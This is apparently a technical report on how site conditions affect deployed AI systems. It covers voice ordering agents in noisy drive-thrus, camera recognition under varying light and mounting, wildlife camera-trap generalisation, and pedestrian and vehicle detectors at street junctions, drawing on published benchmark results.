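- coughs, sneezes and remarks to somebody else, such as "Hold on a second," together about 0.7 times a minute

GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents did much worse.

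| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, clean | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| Tasks completed, realistic | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Agent's interruptions per 100 customer turns | 21 | 14 | 84 |
| Customer's interruptions that failed to stop the agent | 44% | 0% | 25% |
| Remarks to others that the agent correctly ignored | 45% | 10% | 21% |
| Coughs and sneezes correctly ignored | 34% | 5% | 58% |
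| "Mm-hmm" correctly ignored | 85% | 2% | 93% |

All but the first row come from the realistic condition.

xAI's agent completed the most tasks and also interrupted customers most, but that doesn't mean that interrupting helps. Its three-point lead over OpenAI's agent came from the telecom tasks. On retail tasks, which are closer to taking an order, OpenAI's agent completed 45% to xAI's 39% while interrupting far less. A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would miss how often xAI's agent interrupts, which is a serious fault.

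The agents show little sign of detecting whom the customer is addressing. Google's agent failed to stop for 44% of real interruptions and ignored 45% of remarks to other people. The figures were 25% and 21% for xAI's agent, and 0% and 10% for OpenAI's. An agent that treated the two kinds of speech alike would ignore both at similar rates, roughly as these agents did. The comparison is approximate because Ray and colleagues gave agents two seconds to stop after an interruption, but counted a stop within one second of a side remark as an error. The figures for side remarks also include moments when the agent was silent and should have remained silent.

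Some of the errors are also debatable. In one conversation, the customer tells somebody else "Give me a moment," and Google's agent breaks off to answer, "Sure, take your time." A human clerk on the phone might do the same. That doesn't justify the errors on coughs and sneezes, almost all of which triggered OpenAI's agent.

On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added one group of difficulties at a time. Noise alone lowered completion by 4 points on average, while interruptions, side remarks, coughs and "mm-hmm" together lowered it by 7. These conversational events lowered completion by 11 points for Google's agent and 14 for OpenAI's. xAI's agent gained 4 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accents lowered completion by 10 points on average, but in *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) object that the simulated customers' personalities changed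 along with their accents. One of the accented voices was also meant to sound far away.

Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems in 213 scenarios covering airline service, healthcare personnel services and IT support, and varied conditions such as accents and coffee-shop noise separately. They gave separate scores for accuracy and the customer's experience, and no system scored above 0.5 on both. Accents and coffee-shop noise lowered average scores by as much as 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect differed widely between systems and measures.

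Across repeated trials, the median gap on accuracy between the share of scenarios a system passed at least once and the share it passed every time was 0.44. An installer therefore learns very little from one successful order placed while a crosswalk message plays in the background.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer commercial systems in 3,825 simulated conversations. Most were calls to institutions such as banks and insurers, and some required the agent to guide a pedestrian through a city. The best system, again from xAI, completed 49.0% of tasks on a single attempt. The systems that conversed best did not complete the most tasks.

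Bhosale and colleagues also included distractions in their test, at 0.7 a minute, and warn that an agent can score almost perfectly on ignoring them by never acting. They therefore pair that score with measures of completed work, and they give a turn-taking score of zero to any conversation in which the agent leaves a customer's turn unanswered. An installer likewise needs to check both that the agent ignores crosswalk messages and that it still responds to drivers with quiet voices.

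None of this directly tests a case like the woman in the next lane. Negi and colleagues found 26 benchmarks that deal with more than two participants. Only two check what the agent changed, and both use only speech that nobody addressed to the agent. How often a bystander's clear command ends up in a real order is therefore unknown, and a vendor's general benchmark score doesn't measure it.

### A dialogue robot in a shopping mall

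Evidence from real public places is scarcer. Inoue and colleagues put a small robot in a Japanese shopping mall in February 2025 to give visitors directions. On one day it used only Google's cloud speech recognition to decide when a visitor had finished speaking, and on the other it also used a local model that predicts from the sound of the voice when the speaker is about to finish. They had trained this model on about 161 hours of Japanese dialogue, adding background noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 20 dB.

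The robot's average response time fell from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds. The local model made 51% of the decisions, and in those cases the robot responded in 0.71 seconds on average. Visitors also replied slightly faster, after 2.35 seconds instead of 2.61. The robot and the visitor talked over each other about as often as before, 0.34 times per conversation compared with 0.35.

Visitors rated the faster robot higher on smoothness, ease of use and meeting expectations. These ratings are weak evidence, because only 15 people rated each version and none of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing 15 ratings at once. Each version also ran on a single day, so a different crowd could account for some of the difference.

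The experiment shows that a turn-taking model can work quickly in a noisy public place, but it didn't measure replies to passers-by. Inoue and colleagues switched off the microphone whenever the robot spoke, because it would have picked up the robot's own voice. This keeps announcements from interrupting the agent, but a customer has to wait until the agent finishes to correct a wrong order.

### What simulated street noise leaves out

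The simulated street in *τ-Voice* is fairly quiet, with continuous noise that stays around 15 dB below the customer's voice. That is in the easiest of the noisy bands from the room tests, and a drive-thru at a busy junction could be more than 10 dB worse. The outdoor recordings include traffic, trains, horns, engines and sirens, but the simulation has no crosswalk that repeats a sentence and no second customer ordering from the same menu.

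Recorded noise also doesn't react to its surroundings. At a real junction, crosswalk messages get louder with the traffic, drivers raise their voices, and a passenger may answer the agent's question before the driver does. Traffic lights cause some of these sounds to occur together, whereas the simulation plays its bursts at random times.

The simulated customer also receives the agent's words as text, so the agent's voice never reaches its own microphone. Such echo can be a serious problem on real equipment. *Building Voice AI* (Hutchison, 2026) describes an assistant on a phone's speaker that kept cutting itself off. Its first two answers stopped about 25 milliseconds in, though the user had said nothing.

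### Speech sources to check near a microphone

A neighboring drive-thru lane is probably the most dangerous source, because everything said there could be a valid order. For every source, the tester should listen to the reply and compare the order record with what the customer asked for. Negi and colleagues note that a silent agent may still have acted in the background.

| Source | Possible failure | Check at the site |
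|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk signal | "Wait" holds an order, cuts off a reply or shifts the end of a turn | Press the button during the read-back and while a customer pauses, in light and heavy traffic |
| Public address system | A clear announcement interrupts the agent or enters the order | Get the usual wording and play it at normal volume during test orders |
| Drive-thru lane alongside | Items move from one customer's order to another's | Place different orders in both lanes at once and compare the records |
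| Car or shop radio | An advertisement names food, prices or quantities | Play speech and music with the car windows open |
| Passengers | The agent rejects a genuine addition or acts on private talk | Decide whose changes count, then test additions, corrections and side remarks |
| Agent's own loudspeaker | The agent interrupts itself or transcribes its own words | Play long replies at full volume with nobody speaking, and look for stops or new text |

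## Checking light, camera position and background, and their effect on image recognition

At the drive-thru, the voice agent speaks only after a camera detects a waiting car, so low sun or a dirty lens can lose an order by keeping the agent silent. The site affects every step of this detection. Sun or lamps light the car, and the lens and sensor turn the reflected light into pixel values. Software in the camera then adjusts and compresses the picture, and the model gives it a label such as "car waiting".

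### From light to label

The sensor collects light for a set *exposure time*. In bright sun a thousandth of a second may be enough, while at night the camera may need a thirtieth. Anything that moves during the exposure smears across the picture:

blur in pixels = speed × pixels per meter × exposure time

If a car crosses the camera's view at 2 meters per second and each meter of the scene covers 160 pixels, an exposure of 1/1000 second blurs the car by about a third of a pixel, too little to notice. An exposure of 1/30 second blurs it by almost 11 pixels, enough to erase small details.

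The camera can keep the exposure short at night by amplifying the signal, but this also amplifies noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If the average is 10,000 photons, the count varies by about 100, or 1%, but if it is 100, the count varies by about 10, or 10%, which looks like grain. Many cameras smooth out the grain, which also removes fine detail.

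Too much light causes *clipping*. Pixel values in an ordinary picture run from 0 to 255, and anything brighter is stored as 255, so later adjustment cannot recover the lost detail. A single headlight can also spoil the rest of the picture if automatic exposure darkens it to compensate.

After dark, many cameras switch to infrared. They move a filter out of the way, turn on lamps whose light people can't see, and record in black and white. This can change how bright things look as well as removing their color. For example, a dark coat may reflect infrared strongly and look pale. By day, the camera estimates the color of the light and rescales red, green and blue to compensate, which is called *white balance*. A large red sign can skew the estimate toward red, so the camera turns red down. A white car may then look blue-green at a shop with such a sign and white at a shop without one.

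Compression discards detail that people rarely notice, and it degrades small or distant objects most. Night pictures are grainy and grain is hard to compress, so at a fixed data rate less data is left for objects such as cars. A slow connection can also make the software miss an object even when the picture is fine. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which presents a self-hosted wildlife alarm, describes a test in which the software opened a file one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal and sent no alert. Once the software waited for the upload to finish, it identified a zebra in a file sent just as slowly.

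Training on infrared images can make a model better at recognizing them, but no training can restore detail lost to clipping or blur. The installer has to change the lighting, the camera or its position to capture that detail.

### Distance, height and obstruction

For an object that faces the camera near the middle of the picture,

width in pixels = f × real width / distance

where f = (picture width in pixels / 2) / tan(viewing angle / 2). A camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide and a 90-degree view has an f of 960. A car 1.8 meters wide then covers 288 pixels at 6 meters and 72 pixels at 24 meters. Its height shrinks by the same factor of four, so the farther car covers only a sixteenth of the area.

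Many models shrink the picture before they process it. Koh and colleagues resized their pictures to 448 by 448 pixels, which would leave the farther car about 17 pixels wide. A higher-resolution camera may therefore make no difference unless the software crops the picture first or accepts a larger one. A lens with a 45-degree view would widen the farther car from 72 pixels to about 174 before resizing, but at a distance of 6 meters it would show an area only 5 meters wide instead of 12.

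Mounting height involves a similar trade-off. If a van of height H stands between the camera and the lane, with its far end at distance d, a camera at height h can't see the ground for another

d × H / (h − H)

meters behind it. With a van 2.5 meters tall whose far end is 6 meters away, a camera at 3 meters misses the next 30 meters of ground, and a car close behind the van may vanish completely. At 6 meters up, the camera misses only about 4 meters. But it now looks down at the ground 6 meters away at 45 degrees instead of 27, so it sees more roofs and fewer fronts. If the training pictures came from lower cameras, these views will be unfamiliar.

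Beery and colleagues found six problems in wildlife pictures: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, occlusion, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body shows. In one sequence, their classifier labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. Their detectors also performed better on such images when they came from cameras used in training, so an unfamiliar site can make an ordinary image fault more damaging.

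### Why wildlife cameras give the cleanest evidence

A camera trap is a fixed wildlife camera triggered by heat or motion. Its background stays nearly constant, so researchers can keep every picture from one background out of training. Nobody times or frames each shot, so the pictures don't favor sharp, well-lit and centered subjects as most photo collections do. Camera traps also photograph the same species against many backgrounds, so researchers can compare sites without changing the task.

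The comparison isn't perfect, because plants grow, seasons change, and each place has its own mix of animals. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that false triggers, for example when wind moves the branches, can account for as much as 70% of one location's pictures. That dataset covers 414 locations in 12 countries, and the yearly competitions built on such data have split training and test pictures by location since 2018.

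### The gap in 2018 and 2020

In the 2018 study, Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained on pictures from ten cameras, tested on pictures taken on other days by those ten and on pictures from nine unseen cameras, and used the remaining camera for tuning. They tested classification, which names the animal, separately from detection, which draws a box around it.

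Koh and colleagues built a larger benchmark, iWildCam2020-WILDS, with 182 labels. Its training pictures came from 243 cameras in several countries, and its main test pictures came from 48 other cameras.

| Test | Measure | Seen cameras | Unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, naming animals in whole pictures | Error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| 2018, naming animals in cropped pictures | Error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
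| 2018, detecting animals in single pictures | mAP | 77–78 | 70–71 |
| 2018, detecting animals using short bursts | mAP | 85–86 | 84–85 |
| 2020, naming animals in whole pictures | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| 2020, naming animals in whole pictures | Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |

The mAP score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of animals a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. Macro F1 is the average of a similar score calculated for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

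In Beery and colleagues' tests on animal photos, classification errors more than doubled at cameras the model had not seen in training. Cropping out most of the background reduced errors at both familiar and new cameras, but the error rate at new cameras was still more than twice as high. A likely cause is that the classifier learned to use backgrounds as a shortcut. Detection worsened much less, probably because a detector only has to separate animals from background. The detection gap between familiar and new cameras nearly disappeared when the researchers took the most confident result from each burst of up to five pictures. A drive-thru camera could use several frames in the same way.

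The detectors still weren't ready for use. When they were set to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of the boxes they drew were correct.

Training on more pictures from the same cameras barely improved accuracy at unseen cameras. Accuracy on cropped pictures from unseen cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures per camera, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a species needed 20 times as many training examples to reach the same error rate at unseen cameras as at familiar ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines that fit the data poorly.

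In the 2020 test, accuracy fell by only 4 points while macro F1 fell by 16. The most common label was "empty", so a model could score fairly well on accuracy while failing on rare species. A security firm has the same problem if it reports accuracy over thousands of pictures of an empty yard.

Results also depended on which unseen cameras were used. On another 32 cameras that Koh and colleagues kept for tuning, accuracy was 62.7%, about 9 points below the main test, but macro F1 was higher, at 37.4. The two groups differed in species and in the share of empty pictures, so results from one group of held-out sites can be a poor guide to results from another.

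### Region, camera position and night

Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, tried to find out which change makes recognition worse. They collected 12,642 cropped pictures from farmland and forest in three Japanese regions, about three-quarters of them in night infrared. They trained on two regions and tested on the third, using the five most common species. The table gives accuracy for simple classifiers built on two large pretrained models, BioCLIP (trained on pictures of living things and their names) and DINOv2 (a general vision model).

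| Region held out | BioCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9% | 97.5% |
| Shizuoka | 81.6% | 95.5% |
| Wakayama | 59.3% | 80.3% |

A better pretrained model raised accuracy in all three regions, but across the four models tested, accuracy in Wakayama was still 16 to 27 points below the average of the other two. A company that piloted its system only in Mie and Shizuoka would not have seen this gap.

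Mie supplied still photographs and the other regions supplied video frames, so the effects of region and picture type can't be fully separated in this dataset. But picture type doesn't explain Wakayama's low score. When Inoshita and colleagues left out the photographs, accuracy with BioCLIP was 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka.

Inoshita and colleagues tested the effect of camera position by holding out one position in Wakayama at a time and training on the others. A model whose whole network they retrained scored 78.4% to 97.5% at the held-out positions, compared with 72.5% when trained without any pictures from Wakayama. Most of the animals were therefore recognizable, and much of the gap probably came from unfamiliarity rather than from pictures that were harder to identify. But the simple BioCLIP classifier scored only 47.2% to 76.0% at the held-out positions, so pictures from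 nearby cameras may help only if the developer retrains more than the last step of the model. Most of these scores come from single training runs, and two positions had few pictures.

Inoshita and colleagues looked only at sika deer to isolate the effect of light. A model trained on daytime color images recognized 63% of the deer in nighttime infrared images, while one trained on infrared images recognized 75% in daytime images. The dataset has three times as many infrared images as color ones, so the amount of training data could account for some of this difference. Whatever the cause, a model's daytime test results are a poor guide to how well it will work at night.

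In Wakayama, the BioCLIP classifier was often confident when it was wrong. It labeled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs as sika deer with a probability of 97% to 99%. A standard correction to the confidence scores made them more reliable in Mie and Shizuoka but less reliable in Wakayama. An installer can't assume that low confidence scores will reveal a site where a model performs poorly.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

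Researchers have since run newer pretrained models on both older tests. *WildIng* (2026) compares seven models on the 2018 cameras, and the best was WildCLIP, a model adapted to camera-trap pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives scores on the 2020 test for CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. The best score at unseen cameras came from SAE-FT, a method that limits how much fine-tuning can change what CLIP has already learned.

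| Test | Seen cameras | Unseen cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 cameras, original model, accuracy on crops | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11.4 |
| 2018 cameras, WildCLIP, accuracy on crops | 91.7% | 84.5% | 7.2 |
| iWildCam2020-WILDS, original model, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| iWildCam2020-WILDS, CLIP with SAE-FT, macro F1 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

The gap in scores between seen and unseen cameras has narrowed by roughly a third on each test, almost entirely because scores at unseen cameras improved. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP had already reduced the gap on the 2020 test to 11.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from the pretrained model rather than the special method.

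The comparison on the 2018 cameras is approximate, because the newer study used a detector to select its pictures and the test sets differ. Pictures from the nine unseen cameras may also be harder to recognize than those from the ten seen ones. In *WildIng*, CLIP scored 39.1% on the "seen" cameras and 34.7% on the "unseen" ones without training on either group. Some of the 2018 gap may therefore not be due to unfamiliar backgrounds.

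Complete systems now do fairly well at new sites. The wildlife alarm in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* named the right species in 90.1% of pictures from unseen sites in three African countries, with little difference between desert, savanna and woodland. With detection included, it scored 0.916 on a scale from 0 to 1 on its own collection, so the loss at new sites is probably small. Its classifier alone scored 0.991 on crops from that collection, but this isn't a fair baseline because someone had already found the animals. Many of the mistakes at new sites were between similar animals in night infrared pictures.

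Other developers trained its detector, MegaDetector, on millions of pictures from many projects. MegaDetector found an animal in 98.4% of the study's pictures, while two models trained only on the regional collection found one in about 76%. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* attributes the difference to the two-step design, but MegaDetector's much broader training data is at least as likely an explanation. For an installer, a widely trained detector looks like a safer starting point than one trained on a few of the company's own sites.

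Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, got similar results in Britain. A retrained classifier, run after MegaDetector, correctly labeled 88.8% of 20,212 external pictures and 90.5% of a smaller set from contributors with no known overlap with the training data. Training on a tenth of the pictures gave about the same result as training on all of them, which fits what Beery and colleagues found in 2018. Adding pictures from new places probably helps more than adding pictures from the same places.

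The British system also reported an animal in 29.7% of the empty pictures, which would be a serious fault in a camera that watches a mostly empty lane.

*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) mentions an earlier test in Gabon that also reached 90% accuracy at new sites, using 227 independent camera stations. Accuracy depends heavily on the species, the picture quality and the number of empty frames, so a model that scores 90% in one test isn't necessarily better than a model that scores 80% in another.

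*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the field's focus on unseen cameras diverges from what ecologists need in practice. That may be right for a team that keeps the same cameras for years, but a chain that opens a shop every week still needs to know how well the system will work in each new shop on the first day.

### When a system refuses a poor picture

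In Wakayama, Inoshita and colleagues found that keeping only the more confident half of BioCLIP's predictions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 81.5%. Experts would then have to check the other half. A study of eye screening in Thailand shows the problems that can arise when the people who receive the rejected cases aren't ready.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations from 11 clinics that used a Google system to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye. A dark room helps because it widens the pupil and lets more light reach the retina, but many of the clinics had no screening room they could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 pictures as too low in quality to grade.

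The limit was sensibly meant to prevent wrong diagnoses. But patients whose pictures were rejected faced a referral to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day, even if their eyes were healthy. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures they thought they could read themselves. Koh and colleagues cite the study as an example of accuracy falling at new sites, but the rejections are a separate problem, because a system could be right about every picture it accepted and still fail to screen a fifth of the people who came.

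Whoever checks a site should therefore count rejected pictures as well as wrong labels, and find out what happens to each person affected. At a drive-thru, a rejected picture might leave a driver waiting at a speaker post that doesn't respond. Darkening the screening room or adding a lamp to the lane may help more than a new model.

### The camera survey

The surveyor should save pictures exactly as the model will receive them, after compression and transmission, because the installer's screen may show a sharper version.

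| What to record | How | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and seasons | Save pictures at dawn, midday, dusk and night, in dry and wet weather, and repeat in each season | Light, shadows and plants change |
| Glare | Mark the directions of the low sun, headlights, bright signs and shiny surfaces | Clipping removes detail for good |
| Movement | Film a car at its usual speed by day and by night, and note the exposure times | Blur may appear only after dark |
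| Night mode | Record the switch to infrared, then add headlights | The camera may flip back and forth, or its lamps may dazzle it off a nearby wall |
| Object size | Put a reference object at the nearest, usual and farthest positions | Shows how many pixels the model will get |
| Obstructions | Park a tall van in the lane, and look for branches that will have leaves in summer | A clear view in winter may not last |
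| Dirt | Compare pictures before and after cleaning, then again some weeks later | Shows how often the lens needs cleaning |
| Empty scene | Save several hours with nobody there, including wind and rain | Reveals false alarms |

A visit in June can miss the worst glare. At 40 degrees north, the midday sun climbs to about 73 degrees above the horizon in late June but only 27 degrees in late December. Between those dates, the point where it sets also moves more than 60 degrees along the horizon. The surveyor can calculate the sun's path for the whole year, mark the days when the sun comes close to the camera's view, and return on one of them to check for glare.

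A flat board one meter wide with black, gray, white and colored patches works well as the reference object. In images from the camera in the example above, the board should be about 160 pixels wide at 6 meters and 40 at 24 meters. If it is half that wide, the camera may be sending a lower-resolution image or have a wider lens than planned. White patches with pixel values stuck at 255 suggest clipping, and a gray patch that looks orange suggests a white balance error.

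The surveyor should also test whether the model recognizes a car, which the board can't show. This means driving a light car, a dark car and a tall van through the lane by day and by night, stopping each at the farthest likely position, and comparing the camera's reports with what was there.

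## Cameras at street junctions: crosswalks, signals and road layout

A camera at a street junction has to detect whether someone is waiting, as a drive-thru camera does, but it also has to help work out the intended direction of each person or vehicle, because the traffic signals respond to the result.

The model first finds the pedestrians and vehicles in the picture. Software then checks whether each one is inside a *detection zone*, an area a technician has drawn on the camera's view to mark a lane or a place where people wait to cross. If so, the software sends the signal controller a *call*, the same request a pushbutton makes, and the controller gives that lane or crossing its turn. A missed call can leave a pedestrian waiting for a walk signal that never comes, while a false call stops traffic when nobody is waiting.

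### What differs from one junction to the next

Every junction can use the same model, but each camera needs its own detection zones, and these work only while the camera stays still. For a camera 9 meters up watching a stop line 30 meters away, a one-degree tilt from wind or a loose bracket shifts the zone about 2 meters along the road, nearly half a car length.

Camera height also matters at junctions. *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota* (Grossman, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimum camera height of 30 feet, about 9 meters, for two common products. Even at that height, a van 2.5 meters tall whose far end is 20 meters away hides the 8 meters of road behind it.

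Slow walkers need more extra time on long crossings. If engineers allow for a walking speed of 1.07 meters per second, someone who walks at 0.8 needs about 2.5 more seconds than allowed on an 8-meter crossing and 7.5 more on a 24-meter one. Caltrans' *TMS Innovative Product Proof of Concept (POC) Support* (2023) describes a comparison of sensors from three vendors that extend the crossing time when someone is still in the road. That person may be at the far end, where a body half a meter wide spans only 20 pixels for a camera with the 90-degree view used in earlier examples.

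Signal design also affects whether a camera reads a light correctly. Some states mount signals sideways, so a model that learned "top lamp means red" will fail there. LED lamps can also flicker too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp pulses 120 times a second and is dark for half of each cycle, or about 4.2 milliseconds. At an exposure of 1/1000 second, about 38% of pictures fall entirely within the dark part and show a red light as unlit. Checking several frames may not help, because a camera that takes 29.97 frames a second stays almost in step with the lamp and could record it as dark for three seconds. An exposure longer than 4.2 milliseconds always catches some light, but may overexpose the picture in bright sun.

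Grossman and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which headlight glare at night and moving shadows by day caused detector errors. Sunlight reflecting off snow adds glare, and snow may hide the lane markings that keep drivers inside the zones.

### Pedestrian detectors in Florida and Minneapolis

Studies cited by Lin, Kourtellis and colleagues (2019) in *Integration of a Robust Automated Pedestrian Detection System for Signalized Intersections* found that between 40% and 50% of pedestrians don't press the button at a crossing. In work for Florida's transportation department, the team tested two radars and a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat, as ways to request the walk signal automatically.

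All three systems met the basic requirements in controlled tests. Lin and colleagues then set them up side by side at a mid-block crosswalk and a junction on a university campus in Tampa. The systems were supposed to detect people walking toward the crossing and ignore people walking away from it or past it. The table shows the share of each group that triggered a detection, weighted by how common each path was.

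| System | Mid-block, approaching | Mid-block, leaving or passing | Junction, approaching | Junction, leaving or passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radar | 81% | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Second radar | 68% | 37% | 70% | 59% |
| Thermal camera | 95% | 2% | 80% | 6% |

Only the thermal camera met all the requirements. The first radar reacted to people almost regardless of where they were going, a problem that testing only with approaching pedestrians would not have revealed. Both radars could also stop detecting someone who stood still, as people waiting at a signal usually do.

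Lin and colleagues then evaluated the thermal camera at three final sites. It detected an average of 92% of approaching pedestrians at the two mid-block crosswalks, but the rate differed greatly between them.

| Crosswalk | Approaching pedestrians detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Tallahassee, day | 90% | 2% |
| Tallahassee, night | 83% | 3% |
| Tampa, day | 99% | 0% |
| Tampa, night | 98% | 0% |

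Street layout is a likely cause. In Tampa, a strip of grass separates the sidewalk from the curb, so people come down a ramp that is an obvious detection zone. Where the sidewalk runs right along the curb, the zone is smaller, and someone who turns sharply into the crosswalk may barely enter it.

The camera's angle may matter too. At night, the system detected 70% of people carrying umbrellas in Tallahassee and 98% in Tampa. Umbrellas explain most of the drop after dark in Tallahassee, since detection of people in ordinary clothes was 89% by day and 90% at night. Lin and colleagues blame the camera's position and angle, which could account for the difference between the cities but doesn't explain why the Tallahassee camera detected 88% of people with umbrellas by day.

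At the third site, a junction in Tampa, the system detected 68 of 72 waiting pedestrians (94%) and placed a call for 65 of the 72 (90%). It also withheld or canceled the call for 63 of 65 people who left early, so drivers don't stop unnecessarily. But two crosswalks at this junction share a ramp, so a person's position doesn't show which road they want to cross. Labeled pushbuttons avoid this problem. Lin and colleagues suggest painting boxes on the ground to show people where to stand for each crossing.

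Results from Minneapolis were much worse. *Passive Pedestrian Detection Analysis* (2024), a summary by Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT), covers tests of five vendors' systems between 2021 and 2023. The systems detected 23% to 83% of pedestrians, and none met the pass marks, even after vendor updates. FLIR, which made Florida's winning sensor, had the lowest score. MnDOT doesn't name the model, so the two studies may not have tested the same device. Even so, buyers can't assume that a good result in one state will carry over to another.

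### Snow, wind and rain in Minnesota

Grossman and colleagues interviewed Hennepin County and the city of St. Paul, which together run 840 signals, for their 2024 study of vehicle detectors. Both agencies named weather and other environmental conditions as the main cause of failures. St. Paul listed storms, strong winds and heavy snow, while Hennepin County also stressed sun glare.

Grossman and colleagues then studied six junctions in the Twin Cities from December 20, 2022 to January 10, 2023. They compared each camera's vehicle detections with those from another detector at the same junction, such as a wire loop in the pavement. They counted a camera failure when the camera's results departed from their usual pattern but the other detector's didn't. They then looked for weather readings that rose and fell with the detection data around the time of the failure.

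Poor visibility was the most common match, but this method almost guarantees a weather explanation, because the software assigned the three nearest readings when none matched a failure closely. Most of the failures linked to wind occurred at 3 to 7 miles per hour, only a light breeze. The operators' experience is therefore better evidence that weather causes most failures than these correlations are.

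The number of failures differed widely between junctions. One on Highway 65 had the most overall, and another had the most blocked lenses. Grossman and colleagues suspect road geometry or other local factors but didn't identify the cause. Four junctions used Autoscope cameras and two used Iteris cameras, so it is hard to separate the effect of the camera product from that of the location.

The Iteris cameras had fewer failures per camera over the whole period but more during a snowstorm on January 4. An agency that needs cameras most in bad weather, but chooses them by their average failure rate, could therefore end up with the ones that fail more in snow.

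When a camera can't detect traffic, operators can put the signal on *recall*, which gives a lane a green light whether or not anyone is there. Drivers may wait longer, but a snow-covered lens won't leave them stuck at a red light. Hennepin County considers heated lenses essential but still spends $188,000 to $218,000 a year on lens cleaning, or roughly $420 to $480 per junction.

### Replacing the camera with lidar

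Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so it works the same by day and by night. *Investigation of Emerging Sensing and AI/ML Technologies* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the City College of New York, argues that lidar should be the main sensor for tracking people at junctions. Lidar can locate objects to within 1 or 2 centimeters. Thermal cameras also work at night, but they can't trace a path accurately.

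Lidar solves the problem of changing light but is less accurate in bad weather. Li and colleagues cite studies in which its accuracy fell below 60% in heavy rain, while radar stayed above 95%. But radar can't reliably tell one kind of road user from another, so they expect future systems to combine sensors.

Dirt and aging can also disable some of the laser beams. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues deleted beams from existing recordings and ran six detection models on what remained. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for one of the models on recordings from a 64-beam sensor.

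| Beams lost | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| 12 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| 32 | 21.2 | 28.5 | 62.5 |

Li and colleagues describe performance as relatively stable until the lidar loses about 20% of its beams, or 12 beams, and advise agencies to service the sensor at that point. But the pedestrian score has already fallen by more than 8 points by then, so an agency that uses lidar to protect pedestrians should probably service it sooner.

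Losing adjacent beams reduced performance more than losing the same number spread across the sensor. With a quarter of the beams gone, one model's cyclist score fell by about 15 points more when the missing beams were adjacent. Mud and ice cause such gaps, which can remove a person's head and shoulders from the data.

The recordings came from sensors on vehicles. A lidar on a pole scans people from above, so the beams that matter most could be different, and perhaps the 20% limit too. Li and colleagues also installed a lidar at a junction in Manhattan but didn't repeat the beam test with it.

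### Driverless cars and dark signals

Waymo's driverless cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but only the cameras can tell which color a traffic signal is showing. On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the area. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about outages so that cars could proceed more decisively.

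The cars could handle one dark signal, but the confirmation process couldn't keep up with a citywide outage. Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so the 7,000 crossings are of little use for estimating how often cars got stuck. In a legal commentary, Stanford CIS urged the company to be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

Waymo checks its system before entering a new city. Waymo (2023) describes specialists driving the cars by hand, then riding along in self-driving mode, while engineers test the software in a virtual copy of the area. Waymo (2025) adds that the company compares the system's performance with a proven baseline and adjusts for local conditions where needed. Quartz (2026) reports that the company also trained for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before moving into Denver. But San Francisco wasn't a new city for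 Waymo, so passing an entry check doesn't remove the need to prepare for rare events later.

### One general model, or a check at every junction

Waymo argues for one general model. It calls its driving system "generalizable" and says it has fewer local differences to address with every city, but gives no count. Traffic agencies have practical reasons to want one too. Hennepin County and St. Paul both prefer to run a single product so that technicians have only one to learn. New York City is expanding its computer-vision street sensors from 20 junctions to about 100 locations, according to Fox News' *Smart street sensors could be watching your city next*. Tailoring a model to each location would be a lot of work.

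MnDOT concludes that new installations need testing and recalibration throughout deployment. Li and colleagues describe detection systems that work across different environments as a goal three to five years away.

The two positions can be reconciled. A shared model can learn to recognize people with umbrellas, and the wildlife results suggest that training on many places helps. But it can't learn from pictures of other junctions which ramp leads to which crossing at a given junction, or how long people there need to get across. Waymo's experience also transfers poorly to fixed cameras, because a car, unlike a camera on a pole, can slow down or move to get a better view.

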